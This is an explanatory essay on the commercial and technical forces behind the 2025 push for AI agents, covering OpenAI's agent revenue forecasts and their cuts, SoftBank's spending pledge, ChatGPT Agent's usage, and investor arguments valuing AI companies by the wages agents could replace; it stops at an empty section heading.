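# Commercial and investor pressure behind the 2025 "year of agents"

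## The "year of agents" and two explanations for it

In 2025 the leading artificial intelligence companies turned from chatbots, which answer questions, to agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general AI models), released agents that year. Large software vendors such as Microsoft and Salesforce sold agents to businesses. Executives and journalists called 2025 the "year of agents".

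Observers explain the turn to agents in two ways. On the commercial explanation, agents arrived when they did, and in the form they did, because AI companies needed revenue and faced pressure from investors, customers and rivals. On the capability explanation, agents were the next thing the technology allowed, and someone would have built them anyway. If the commercial explanation is nearer the truth, different incentives might have led companies to build something else, whereas on the capability explanation they would at most have delayed agents.

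### What counts as an agent

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools such as a browser or a code editor. If someone wants a restaurant table for four on Friday evening, a chatbot replies with text, listing a few suitable restaurants and perhaps suggesting they book early. The person then opens the websites, finds the first place full, tries another and types in a name and phone number.

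An agent takes over those remaining steps. Its language model writes a request for an action, such as opening a booking page. Ordinary software performs the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action. If seven o'clock is full, it can try eight, or another restaurant. The loop ends when the confirmation page appears, or when the system stops trying and hands the job back to the user.

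Companies used "agent" to mean different things. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he had avoided the word for about two years because everyone seemed to mean something different by it. When he asked for definitions on Twitter, he received 211. He settled on defining an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's usage was close to his. Willison's note *Building effective agents* praises two of its employees, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, for reserving "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps and "workflow" for systems in which programmers fix the steps beforehand. OpenAI's usage was looser. Its press material for an October 2025 conference defined an agent as a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user" (Willison, 2025). The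 company also used the name for a ChatGPT feature that operates a browser and for a software kit for programmers. Willison also kept meeting business people who used "agent" to mean a replacement for a member of staff. In September 2025 he dismissed that idea as science fiction, because no one can hold software accountable for its decisions.

These differences matter because a company could truthfully announce in 2025 that it had shipped agents, meaning products that run tools in a loop, while its customers took it to mean software that could work like an employee. Anyone can check whether a product runs tools in a loop, but whether it works "independently" depends on how much supervision the buyer had in mind. Agency also comes in degrees, and a chatbot that can search the web already has a little. As Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic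 Risks*, agency grows with a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and the range of actions open to it.

### From an interview to a slogan

The slogan goes back at least to the start of October 2024, when Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that 2025 would be the year agentic systems "finally hit the mainstream". According to a summary of the article on the news site OODA Loop, he gave the technical reason that such systems "are going to become possible". OpenAI had just widened access to o1, its first reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers.

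The forecast, though, came in the same week that OpenAI was trying to close a funding round at a valuation of $150 billion. (A valuation is the price investors put on a whole company when they buy part of it.) The newspaper described agents as one way for OpenAI to turn technical advances into profits. Within days the company had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and The Decoder's *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, asks investors to avoid funding rivals* (2024) described agents as its new growth driver. The forecast therefore had both a technical reason and an audience of investors from its first week, and quoting it cannot settle which mattered more.

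Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same forecast at a developer conference. He said 2025 was when "agents will work" and showed a voice assistant ordering fruit by telephone, according to ITPro's *OpenAI could be plotting a foray into the world of AI agents*. His best-known version, in the early January 2025 blog post "Reflections", was more cautious than most later retellings. Altman (2025) wrote that "we may see" the first agents "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". In the same post, he wrote that OpenAI's founders had not expected to need "such a crazy amount of capital".

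Two weeks later Fortune (2025) reported that Altman was telling enthusiasts to lower their expectations, after teasers from OpenAI staff had set off rumours that the company had already built human-level AI. But OpenAI was still promoting agents. The next day, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Weil said that ChatGPT would go from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you". He gave modest examples, such as filling in forms and getting restaurant reservations. Axios ran the interview under the headline *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025), and two days later OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser.

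In February Altman went further in another post, "Three Observations", writing that agents would "eventually feel like virtual co-workers". He asked readers to imagine a software agent able to do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days, and then a million of them. He also wrote that such an agent would need a lot of human supervision and would be surprisingly bad at some things. By June he considered the forecast fulfilled, writing that 2025 had "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work", though the only kind of work he named was writing code.

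A year after "Reflections", the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, writing that agents had not joined the workforce. ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's general-purpose agent, tried for fourteen minutes to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website and failed. Newport quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought the industry had overpredicted and preferred the phrase "Decade of the Agent". He also quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who believed language models would never deliver on the promise.

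Newport made an exception for programming, where he found agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex "impressively adept". He dated these tools to the years before 2025, but Claude Code came out in February 2025, so its success counts against his verdict on that year. Marcus's "never" also now looks wrong, at least for software. By March 2026, Willison (2026), in *What is agentic engineering?*, was giving a name to the practice of developing software with coding agents. In late 2026, the strongest models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Newport's verdict still holds for office work other than programming in 2025, and Altman's forecast did fail there.

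### The case for money

By the autumn of 2024 the leading chatbots were getting hard to tell apart. The Financial Times column *OpenAI feels competitors breathing down its neck* noted how little separated the latest GPT from Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, and cited Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, on language models becoming "more of a commodity". Sellers of a commodity struggle to charge more than their rivals, and OpenAI had a very large valuation to justify. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT had a reported ten million subscribers paying $20 a month, which comes to $200 million a month, or $2.4 billion in annualized revenue (recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year). Investors had just valued the company at about 65 times that sum. OpenAI had other income as well, but a product that did users' work for them might justify that valuation in a way that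 a better chatbot at $20 a month would not.

The timing of the announcements also looks suspicious. Microsoft, Salesforce and Workday all put agents at the centre of their AI plans in September 2024, and Google and Meta signalled that they would follow. Yet nobody was offering a dependable general agent at the time. Anthropic conceded that its own early attempt was "at times cumbersome and error-prone", ITPro reported. On the commercial explanation, the companies were racing for position, and each made its announcement because the others had. But the timing could also be innocent. Models were improving at several developers at once, and software vendors that build on other companies' models can be ready at the same time without copying each other.

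Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, and his colleagues give the most developed version of the view that incentives steered the technology. Their paper is mainly about the risk that humans could lose control of very capable agents. They list profit first among the causes of the AI race, alongside national security and people's tendency to believe what suits their interests. Private capital now pays for most AI research, and they cite computer scientist Stuart Russell's estimate that human-level AI would be worth around 10 quadrillion dollars. They argue that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems.

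The paper goes beyond complaining about greed by proposing an alternative to agents, called "Scientist AI". It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain the available data with an inference machine that uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Its training would not reward it for changing the world. It could suggest experiments to human scientists, or estimate the chance that an action proposed by an agent would do harm and block the action if the chance were too high. If such a system could deliver much of what people want from AI, companies did not have to build agents, and money is a plausible reason they did.

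Two admissions in the paper weaken the inference. Its authors accept that many of the tasks people perform require agency. They also accept that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to reach a goal and reporting what happened after each action, which is more or less Willison's loop. Keeping it from being used as an agent would therefore require rules or restraint, and the authors call for both. In February 2025 it was also still a research plan, so there was no product to compare with Operator. The paper supports the claim that companies could have spent their research money differently, but it does not show that customers would have been satisfied with the result.

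### The case for the technology

The idea of software that acts is much older than any AI company's revenue plan. In a 1984 interview that Willison (2025) found, Steve Jobs called the computers of the day tools and predicted that the next stage would be computers as "agents", maturing around 1990. He was wrong by decades, presumably because the technology wasn't ready rather than because commercial interest was lacking. This illustrates the capability explanation, which is that people had wanted agents for a long time and got them when models became good enough.

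*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, makes the fullest argument that agents were coming regardless. It responds to a proposal, popularized by Holden Karnofsky, to make AI safe by building only "tool AIs". Like Google Maps, a tool AI calculates the best option and displays it, and a person decides whether to act. Gwern argues that agents have two advantages over tools.

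AI systems that need a human check lose economically because the person becomes the bottleneck. If the check takes up half the time a process needs, speeding up everything else, even to no time at all, can at most double the overall speed. If the check takes a share *h* of the time, the limit is 1/*h*. As the machine gets faster, the check takes up a larger share of the total time. Eventually the person may also stop adding quality. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, human judgement was valuable at first, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games. Gwern also wrote that people using Google Maps want to be at their destination, not to have good directions.

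In the more original half of the essay, Gwern argued that agents also become more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which examples to learn from, how long to think about a hard case, and what to look up. Gwern's standard example was AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind. Training on records of human games brought it to the level of a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. Gwern also gave a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and just answer.

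The proof is narrower than it seems. As Gwern acknowledged, it holds only where the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also compares the best possible systems, while customers in 2025 were choosing between actual ones, and a chatbot plus an attentive person beats an agent that cannot work a drop-down menu. What happened after 2016 also partly contradicted the essay. The chatbots that made OpenAI famous got most of their knowledge from predicting existing text, and they sold extremely well as tools. Not everyone accepted the economic argument, either. Gwern's own reading list includes a 2019 report by Eric Drexler, who expected narrow tools to win in the market despite the advantages of agency. Still, the essay has held up well as a long-range forecast of the direction of the pressure.

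Others hold the view for less theoretical reasons. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, treated action as the stage that follows conversation. In *Agents of action*, he called it the moment when AI "isn't just talking to us, it's doing things", and expected 2025 to be "a big year". He had products to promote, so his account deserves less weight. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason unrelated to revenue, which is that people will make agents anyway "because ML researchers love making things".

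### Three things to explain

Gwern's essay is hard to classify under one explanation. Half of it is about markets, but it also gives no date for the arrival of agents, so whether they arrived in 2021 or 2035 would not affect whether its argument is correct. Much of the disagreement comes from treating "why agents?" as one question when it is at least three.

The capability explanation starts with an advantage in explaining why anyone built agents at all, because people have long wanted them and the agent loop is simple to build once a capable model exists. The commercial explanation works only if companies passed over a credible alternative, and the Scientist AI is the best candidate.

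The choice of 2025 is much harder to explain, because the possible technical and financial causes came at almost the same time. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and closed its funding round in early October. Either could have led an executive to name the following year.

Companies sold agents as autonomous workers, though nothing in a loop of tool calls makes it a colleague. Altman described a system that would need constant direction and, in the same passage, called it a co-worker. Money is an obvious possible motive, since employers spend far more on wages than on software. But an executive may also have sincerely expected the product to match the label within months.

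### How both can be true, and how to tell

The two explanations are more compatible than their proponents sometimes suggest. A product must be possible to build, and someone must pay for it. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies are trying to make AI agentic because it makes business sense, users want it and investors are excited. It also says that training a model to succeed at harder tasks tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its makers intended that.

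Money and capability also cause each other. In "Three Observations" Altman put the intelligence of a model at roughly the logarithm of the resources spent on training and running it. If that is right, each equal step up in ability means multiplying the spending by the same factor: a first step that takes the bill from $10 million to $100 million leads to a second that takes it to $1 billion. So "the next thing the technology allowed" was already something that investors had paid for, and they had paid because they expected it. The useful question is which of the two decided a particular matter, and that requires looking at particular decisions. Four questions apply to each of them:

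- Which came first, the revenue plan or the working system?
- Who asked for it?
- What did the company do when money and technical readiness pulled apart?
- Would it have been built without the money?

A revenue plan for agents that predates any working system suggests a commercial motive, though not conclusively, because a company may budget for something its researchers already expect. It also matters who first asked for agents. A customer with a tedious task, an investor who needs a story about growth, and an executive startled by a rival's launch all exert commercial pressure, but each would push for a different product. If the first request came from engineers who wanted agents for their own use, the commercial explanation is weaker.

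The third question is probably the most revealing. When commercial incentives and technical readiness favor the same decision, a company's conduct fits either explanation. When they conflict, the company has to choose whether to release an agent that does not yet work well, hold back one that would sell, or drop a technically promising project that earns nothing. The fourth question is a counterfactual, so nobody can answer it outright. The closest evidence comes from people who built agents with no revenue target, but even they mostly relied on models that someone else's investors had paid to train.

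## OpenAI's revenue forecasts for agents

In early 2025 OpenAI told investors how much it expected agents to earn each year through 2029. The Information, a technology news site, obtained the documents, and other outlets repeated its figures. Because the forecast gives dates and amounts, readers can check fairly directly whether OpenAI was counting on agent revenue before it had an agent that customers would pay for.

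### What the forecast contained

OpenAI took in $3.7 billion in 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion*, the company expected about $13 billion in 2025, $125 billion in 2029 and $174 billion in 2030. It expected agents to bring in $3 billion in 2025 and $29 billion in 2029, or 23% of the total in both years. Revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions would grow from $8 billion to $50 billion over the same period. Sales through the API, which lets programmers build OpenAI's models into their own products, would grow from $2 billion to $22 billion. Most of the remaining $25 billion in 2029 would come from monetizing ChatGPT's free users.

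OpenAI told "some potential and current investors" that agents and other new products would together earn more than ChatGPT subscriptions by the end of the decade, according to a report that Slashdot reproduced in *OpenAI Forecasts Revenue Topping $125 Billion in 2029* (2025).

Critics mostly attacked OpenAI's forecast for 2029, but its forecast of $3 billion in agent revenue for 2025 is odder. The company had no agent revenue in 2024. ChatGPT subscriptions earned about $3.5 billion that year, two years after the chatbot's launch, and OpenAI was telling investors that agents would earn nearly as much in their first year.

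### Why OpenAI needed the number

OpenAI expected to spend $46 billion more in cash than it took in from 2025 through 2028. The Decoder puts the yearly shortfall at about $7 billion in 2025 and $20 billion at its peak in 2027. For 2029, the company forecast that it would take in $12 billion more than it spent.

That turnaround depended on agents. OpenAI expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, to be nearly 70% by 2029. If agents earned the same margin as the rest of the business, their $29 billion in revenue would leave about $20 billion. Without that money, the $12 billion surplus would become a deficit of about $8 billion. Losing the revenue from free users would also produce a deficit, so the plan needed both new businesses to succeed.

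OpenAI needed investors to cover its losses. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor run by Masayoshi Son, led a funding round that eventually reached $41 billion. According to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, SoftBank invested $7.5 billion in April 2025 and $22.5 billion at a second closing, and other investors supplied $11 billion. The round valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money, about 20 times the revenue it expected for 2025. The Information wrote in April that OpenAI's revenue forecasts "go a long way in explaining" why investors accepted that price.

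A forecast like this is first used to attract investors and can later become a team's target. OpenAI commits to computing capacity years ahead, assuming that future revenue will pay for it. It also has to raise more money soon. Fortune (2025) described Altman's strategy as one that "requires near-constant fundraising", and potential investors in the next round can compare the last forecast with the results. Managers therefore need each product to earn roughly its share for the year. Engineers can't do much with an annual sum, so someone has to convert it into a price and a number of users, and assign a team to find those users.

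OpenAI wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use ChatGPT Agent, which it launched in July 2025, The Information reported. This goal may have come from the $3 billion forecast, but that is an inference, since a product team might pick a round number like 10% anyway. Missed sales goals do matter inside OpenAI, though. When the company missed several in 2026, staff worried about paying for infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

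### How many agents is $29 billion?

Investors also heard what an agent might cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly prepares to launch AI agents with monthly fees* lists three tiers: $2,000 a month for an agent aimed at "high-income knowledge workers", $10,000 for one that develops software, and $20,000 for a PhD-level research assistant. An ordinary ChatGPT subscription cost $20 to $200 a month.

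At $2,000 a month, a subscription brings in $24,000 a year, so $29 billion in annual revenue would require about 1.2 million subscriptions. At $20,000 a month, it would require about 121,000. The table shows the same calculation for the other prices and for the first-year forecast.

| Monthly price | Revenue per year from one subscription | Subscriptions needed for $3 billion (2025) | Subscriptions needed for $29 billion (2029) |
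|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $240 | 12.5 million | 121 million |
| $200 | $2,400 | 1.25 million | 12.1 million |
| $2,000 | $24,000 | 125,000 | 1.2 million |
| $10,000 | $120,000 | 25,000 | 242,000 |
| $20,000 | $240,000 | 12,500 | 121,000 |

The customer numbers in the lower rows aren't absurd. *OpenAI Expects Revenue Will Triple to $12.7 Billion This Year* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) noted that OpenAI already had a million paid users of its corporate versions of ChatGPT by September 2024. The price is the difficulty. A company will pay $24,000 a year for software that does a good part of an employee's work, but hardly anyone will pay that much for help with restaurant bookings. At $20 a month, OpenAI would need 121 million agent subscribers, when it had about 35 million paying users of any kind in mid-2025. So the forecast relied on agents being good enough to sell at a price near a salary.

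OpenAI included ChatGPT Agent in existing ChatGPT subscriptions, which cost at most a tenth of the lowest reported agent price. This also makes agent revenue harder to measure, because payments from subscribers who stayed for the agent would probably have been counted as ChatGPT revenue.

### SoftBank's $3 billion

On 3 February 2025, SoftBank Group (2025) announced that it would spend $3 billion a year "to deploy OpenAI's solutions across its group companies", which on paper could have supplied OpenAI's entire first-year forecast for agent revenue. The centrepiece was "Cristal intelligence", a system of agents customized for each business, which SoftBank's telecoms company planned to use to automate over 100 million workflows. News had emerged days earlier that SoftBank was in talks to lead OpenAI's funding round, and The Information called it OpenAI's "newest benefactor" that month.

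SoftBank's $3 billion pledge was for OpenAI's products in general, although SoftBank advertised it as a bet on agents. SoftBank said it included ChatGPT Enterprise, the corporate chatbot, for employees across the group. NBC San Diego also listed the API and custom models, with Operator as one item among several. The Decoder described the pledge as money for agent products, and the match between the two $3 billion figures suggests a connection.

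OpenAI's 2025 revenue forecast included spending that SoftBank had pledged, but it is less clear how much. M.G. Siegler's *Microsoft Outsources OpenAI's Ambitions to SoftBank* quotes The Information's February report that expected revenue for 2025 was slightly higher than the previous autumn's forecast "thanks to the SoftBank spending". The New York Times had reported a 2025 forecast of $11.6 billion in September 2024, and by March 2025 the figure was $12.7 billion. The forecast rose by $1.1 billion after a pledge of $3 billion, so OpenAI either assumed that SoftBank would start slowly or lowered its expectations elsewhere.

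Siegler also wrote that SoftBank would account for a third of OpenAI's revenue that year, but SoftBank's $3 billion would be 24% of the expected $12.5 billion. The fraction may have come from OpenAI's expected revenue growth over 2024, of which $3 billion is about a third. Siegler's worry was still reasonable, because an investor that is also a large customer can raise the revenue on which its own investment is valued. At 20 times revenue, $3 billion in sales would support about $60 billion of valuation, though investors don't value such a young company by so simple a rule.

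SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025, 29% of what it had pledged. The payment appears in audited accounts that the technology critic Ed Zitron published in June 2026 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) reported that the Financial Times had confirmed the accounts with people familiar with them. The payment covers everything SoftBank bought, so the company spent at most $867 million on agents, and probably less.

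Delay explains at least some of this. SoftBank had promised a yearly rate of spending without saying when the first year would begin. The joint venture to sell the system to large Japanese companies was announced with the pledge in February but didn't launch until 5 November (SoftBank Group, 2025). Three months later, SoftBank was still preparing the system, now spelled "Crystal intelligence", for a rollout within 2026 (SoftBank, 2026). SoftBank could hardly have spent billions on a system that wasn't ready, and both companies must have known in February 2025 that it didn't yet exist.

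### What subscribers did with ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent peaked around its launch at four million weekly users among paying subscribers, according to The Information, or about 11% of the 35 million people then paying for ChatGPT. A few months later, it had fewer than one million weekly users, less than 3% of that base.

ChatGPT had 680 million weekly users at the time, so the goal of 10% meant 68 million people. The agent's peak of four million was only 0.6%. The goal was nearly twice the number of paying subscribers, so OpenAI could have met it only by opening the agent to free users, which would have taken a lot of computing power and brought in little immediate income. If the goal did come from a financial plan, the plan was oddly vague about who would pay.

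A person with knowledge of the effort told The Information that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that uses a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some didn't know it existed, and that it had problems with speed, reliability and security. Better advertising might have fixed the first two problems, but the agent's slowness and unreliability suggest that OpenAI released it before the technology was ready for general use. Technical problems explain the drop in use somewhat better, because millions of subscribers found the agent and then stopped using it. But they might also have stopped using a dependable agent if it had no obvious purpose.

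OpenAI responded by turning to agents with narrower jobs, such as Shopping Research, which recommends products.

### Two cuts to the forecast

OpenAI halved its forecast of agent revenue for 2025 to $1.4 billion during the months in which ChatGPT Agent was losing users. The cut reflected sales that year. In September, eMarketer's *OpenAI’s ballooning costs, falling API forecasts could ripple through AI partner stacks* reported that OpenAI had separately cut $26 billion from its forecast of agent revenue for the rest of the decade.

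The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* gives the revised figures by year. The table compares them with the forecast from the start of the year, in rounded billions of dollars.

| Year | Agents, early 2025 | Agents, September 2025 | ChatGPT, early 2025 | ChatGPT, September 2025 | Total, early 2025 | Total, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
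| 2026 | 6 | 3 | 14 | 20 | 29 | 30 |
| 2027 | 10 | 7 | 24 | 35 | 54 | 60 |
| 2028 | 18 | 15 | 38 | 50 | 86 | 100 |
| 2029 | 29 | 25 | 50 | 70 | 125 | 145 |

The yearly differences for agents add up to about $15 billion through 2029, well short of $26 billion. The larger figure presumably includes 2030, when OpenAI now expected $25 billion from agents, the same as in 2029.

Total revenue held up because ChatGPT did better than planned. OpenAI now expected almost $10 billion from ChatGPT in 2025, around $2 billion more than it had forecast at the start of the year, and an extra $70 billion over six years. But computing costs were growing even faster than ChatGPT revenue, The Information reported. OpenAI raised its expected cash burn through 2029 to $115 billion, about $80 billion more than before.

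Some of the lost agent revenue may have been counted as ChatGPT subscription revenue instead. According to eMarketer, OpenAI was considering building agents into ChatGPT rather than selling them separately, in which case people would pay for them through an ordinary subscription. That can't account for the whole cut, though, because few subscribers were still using ChatGPT Agent a few months after its launch.

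SoftBank's slow start may also have contributed. Its payments fell about $2.1 billion short of a full year's pledge, more than the $1.4 billion that OpenAI cut from its 2025 agent forecast. If OpenAI had counted much of the pledge as agent revenue, SoftBank's delay could explain the first cut just as well as disappointment among four million customers could. The published figures don't show where OpenAI counted the pledge.

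### Did anyone steer by these numbers?

Some may dismiss forecasts like OpenAI's as guesswork for investors that has no effect on what engineers build. In 2026 Martin Peers of The Information advised the company to stop issuing them, asking how anyone could take a revenue figure for 2030 seriously. He cited the analyst Jim Chanos, who had suggested that the projections were maybe "just guesses". OpenAI had repeatedly raised its 2030 forecast, from $174 billion to $200 billion in 2025 and to $284 billion by the time Peers wrote.

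In *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, the technology journalist John Battelle (2025) called OpenAI's revenue forecast a fantasy when it became public in April. The forecast implied that revenue would double every year for five years, whereas Google's grew a little over 70% a year in the five years from 2003, and Facebook's nearly 50% a year in a comparable period. Battelle thought OpenAI could grow that fast only by selling advertising.

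The forecast's first year didn't support the charge that it was fantasy. In March, OpenAI told investors to expect $12.7 billion in revenue for 2025, and it took in $13.07 billion, according to accounts published by Zitron, who had been one of the forecast's harshest critics. The total was accurate to within 3%, though OpenAI misjudged where the money would come from.

The objection is therefore strong for the distant years but weaker for 2025. A product manager in 2025 probably didn't make decisions because of a forecast for 2029. But OpenAI revised its 2025 forecast within months, which means people there were comparing it with sales.

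Investors, however, hardly seem to have minded the miss on agents. In September, after OpenAI had lowered its agent forecast, several were ready to buy its shares at a valuation of $500 billion, up from $300 billion in August, according to The Decoder. They were paying for growth in total revenue, which was coming from ChatGPT. The forecast therefore explains only part of the push for agents. It put OpenAI under pressure to earn about $13 billion in 2025, but the company could partly make up for a shortfall in agent revenue with revenue from other products.

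### Promised first, earned later

OpenAI had a working agent of a sort when it made the forecast. Operator, its browser agent, came out in late January 2025, less than two weeks before SoftBank's pledge, and its engineers must have begun work on it well before that. The forecast therefore can't show that the wish for revenue started the project. However, OpenAI did predict large revenue from agents before any agent had earned it.

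The SoftBank Group announcement in February said that OpenAI's reasoning models "will evolve into agents" in 2025. In April The Information pointed out that some of the products behind OpenAI's forecast might not exist yet. It also quoted the founder of an e-commerce software company, who said that agents would make up a price if the real one was inside a drop-down menu. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent three months later, and Newport found that it also had trouble with drop-down menus.

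The demand for agents on this scale came from OpenAI's own plans and from SoftBank, which wanted to automate work and protect its investment, rather than from ChatGPT's subscribers. Only about a ninth of subscribers used ChatGPT Agent even in its peak week. When the technology fell short of its commercial plans, OpenAI released the agent anyway, then lowered its revenue forecast for agents and relied on its chatbot.

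Demand for agents appeared later, for different products. OpenAI estimated that about ten million people a week were using its programming agent Codex or ChatGPT Work by July 2026 (The Next Web, 2026).

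## Valuing AI companies by the wages their agents could replace

OpenAI reportedly considered charging as much as $20,000 a month for an agent, which is far above normal software prices but comparable to a high salary for a senior researcher. Venture capitalists had been comparing AI with salaries since at least 2024. Companies buy ordinary business software from their technology budgets, because they still have to pay someone to use it. An agent that finishes the work could be paid for from the labour budget (what the company spends on wages and outsourced services), which is many times larger. By 2026 investors were using this argument to explain why Anthropic was worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

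### A gap that software budgets could not fill

In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, warned that the industry was spending far more on AI than it was earning. His essay "AI's $600B Question" started from Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips, which he expected to reach a yearly rate of about $150 billion by the end of 2024. He doubled that figure to $300 billion because chips account for roughly half the cost of a data centre, then doubled it again to allow a 50% profit margin for the companies that use the computing power. AI therefore had to bring in $600 billion to pay back one year of spending. Even with generous guesses about what the big technology companies earned from AI, Cahn found a shortfall of about $500 billion.

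Software customers could hardly fill a gap of that size. *Generative AI's Act o1*, published in October by Cahn's colleagues at Sequoia Capital, put the whole shift to cloud software at $350 billion, so AI companies could have taken over that entire market and still missed his $600 billion target. The labour budget is big enough, since Foundation Capital, another venture firm, estimated in 2024 that AI could compete for $4.6 trillion of it, and Cahn's target is 13% of that.

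### How Foundation Capital reached $4.6 trillion

A company that buys the bookkeeping program QuickBooks still has to do its own books. In *AI leads a service as software paradigm shift*, Foundation Capital expected start-ups to sell the finished tax work instead, with an AI accountant doing it and the start-up responsible for the result. It estimated the market for this kind of service at $4.6 trillion, the total of two sums of $2.3 trillion each.

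The first is global salaries in four fields. Sales and marketing staff earn $1.1 trillion a year, and more than 30 million software engineers and data scientists earn nearly $1 trillion. Security and human resources salaries make up the remaining $200 billion or so.

The second sum is spending on outsourced services, a figure Foundation Capital credits to the research firm Gartner. It is supposed to cover both IT services and business process services, such as data entry and transcription. But it equals Gartner's 2028 forecast for IT services alone, $2.3 trillion. Gartner put IT services at $1.5 trillion in 2024. With that figure, and about $300 billion for business process services, the total comes to about $4.1 trillion.

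Foundation Capital was describing what was at stake over five years, so using a forecast for 2028 isn't unreasonable, although it is odd to combine it with what look like current salaries. The two sums probably also overlap. The first would include the salary of an engineer at an Indian outsourcing company, and the second would include what the client pays for that engineer's work. India exports about $240 billion of IT services a year, so the overlap could be large.

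These corrections are small, and the $4.6 trillion was never meant to be exact. A bigger problem is that it counts everything companies spend on this work without estimating how much of the work AI could do. For business process services, Foundation Capital did report such a projection from Gartner, which expected AI to add $28 billion to the market over four years. That is about 9% of the market's expected size in 2027, in a field that Foundation Capital considered long ripe for automation.

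Its main comparison also makes the opportunity for AI companies look too large. Salesforce, whose software keeps track of a company's customers, had yearly revenue of $35 billion, while companies worldwide spent 31 times as much on sales and marketing salaries. But this compares one company's revenue with an entire market, and a single seller of AI sales agents would also get only a share of its market.

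Foundation Capital wrote of the sales representative's job that "AI can now do everything but eat dinner", though few sales managers in 2024 would have agreed. The firm had a stake in Wizia, a start-up selling an AI that finds potential customers and emails them.

### Charging for results

Sequoia's October essay makes the same argument under nearly the same name, "service-as-a-software", but covers pricing in more detail. Cloud software companies usually charge per seat, meaning per employee with a login, so they lose revenue when their software replaces a customer's workers. If a customer with 100 support staff pays $100 a month per seat, and the software becomes good enough to halve the staff, the seller's monthly income falls from $10,000 to $5,000.

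Sierra, Sequoia's main example, avoids this by charging for each customer problem its agent resolves. When the agent fails, it passes the customer to a human. Sequoia acknowledged that many jobs have no such easy fallback. It saw a pattern of companies first selling an assistant that a person supervises and later removing the supervision.

Sequoia also expected cheap labour to create new demand. Companies hire experts to find weaknesses in their computer systems by attacking them, but only occasionally, because the experts are expensive. The start-up XBOW was automating these tests. If the tests became cheap enough to run continuously, companies could spend more on them in total than they had ever paid the experts. Existing wages are therefore not a strict upper limit on the revenue from agents.

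In its 2024 form, however, the labour-budget thesis gave investors little reason to buy shares in frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In the essay, Sequoia expected the profits to go to start-ups that fit models to particular jobs, and called the market for the models themselves "a knife-fight". The price of using GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had fallen 98% in about a year. Sequoia also thought that financial investors in model developers suffered from a "wowed by science" bias.

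Sequoia returned to the theme in 2026 with an essay called "Services: The New Software".

### From start-ups to Anthropic

Anthropic had made investors a similar promise before either venture firm wrote its essay. In April 2023, TechCrunch obtained a pitch the company was using to raise money for a model it called "Claude-Next". Anthropic told investors that such models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy", and that whoever trained the best ones in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Anthropic had no agent to sell at the time. The pitch is better described as an ambition than as a valuation method, because it contained no sum like Foundation Capital's.

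In early 2026, Sebastian Duesterhoeft, a partner at Lightspeed Venture Partners, which had backed Anthropic, told the Financial Times that AI "captures labour spend" because at some point it takes over a person's work from beginning to end. He contrasted this with ordinary business software, which competes for IT budgets. According to The Decoder's *Investors believe AI will replace labor costs instead of just software*, this reasoning supported the funding round then under way, which valued Anthropic at $350 billion.

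Duesterhoeft took an argument that Sequoia had made for start-ups that pay to use AI models and applied it to a model developer. The argument works for a developer only if the developer sells finished work itself, or if its model is so much better than the others that the start-ups have to pay whatever it asks.

Shares in traditional software companies fell around the same time, partly on news that Goldman Sachs planned to automate banking roles. A customer with fewer employees buys fewer software seats, and some investors seem to have concluded that agents would take money from software budgets as well as labour budgets. Sequoia's backers had asked in 2024 whether AI would destroy its cloud companies. Sequoia first said no, but by the time of the October essay it was "no longer so sure".

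### The $30 trillion estimate

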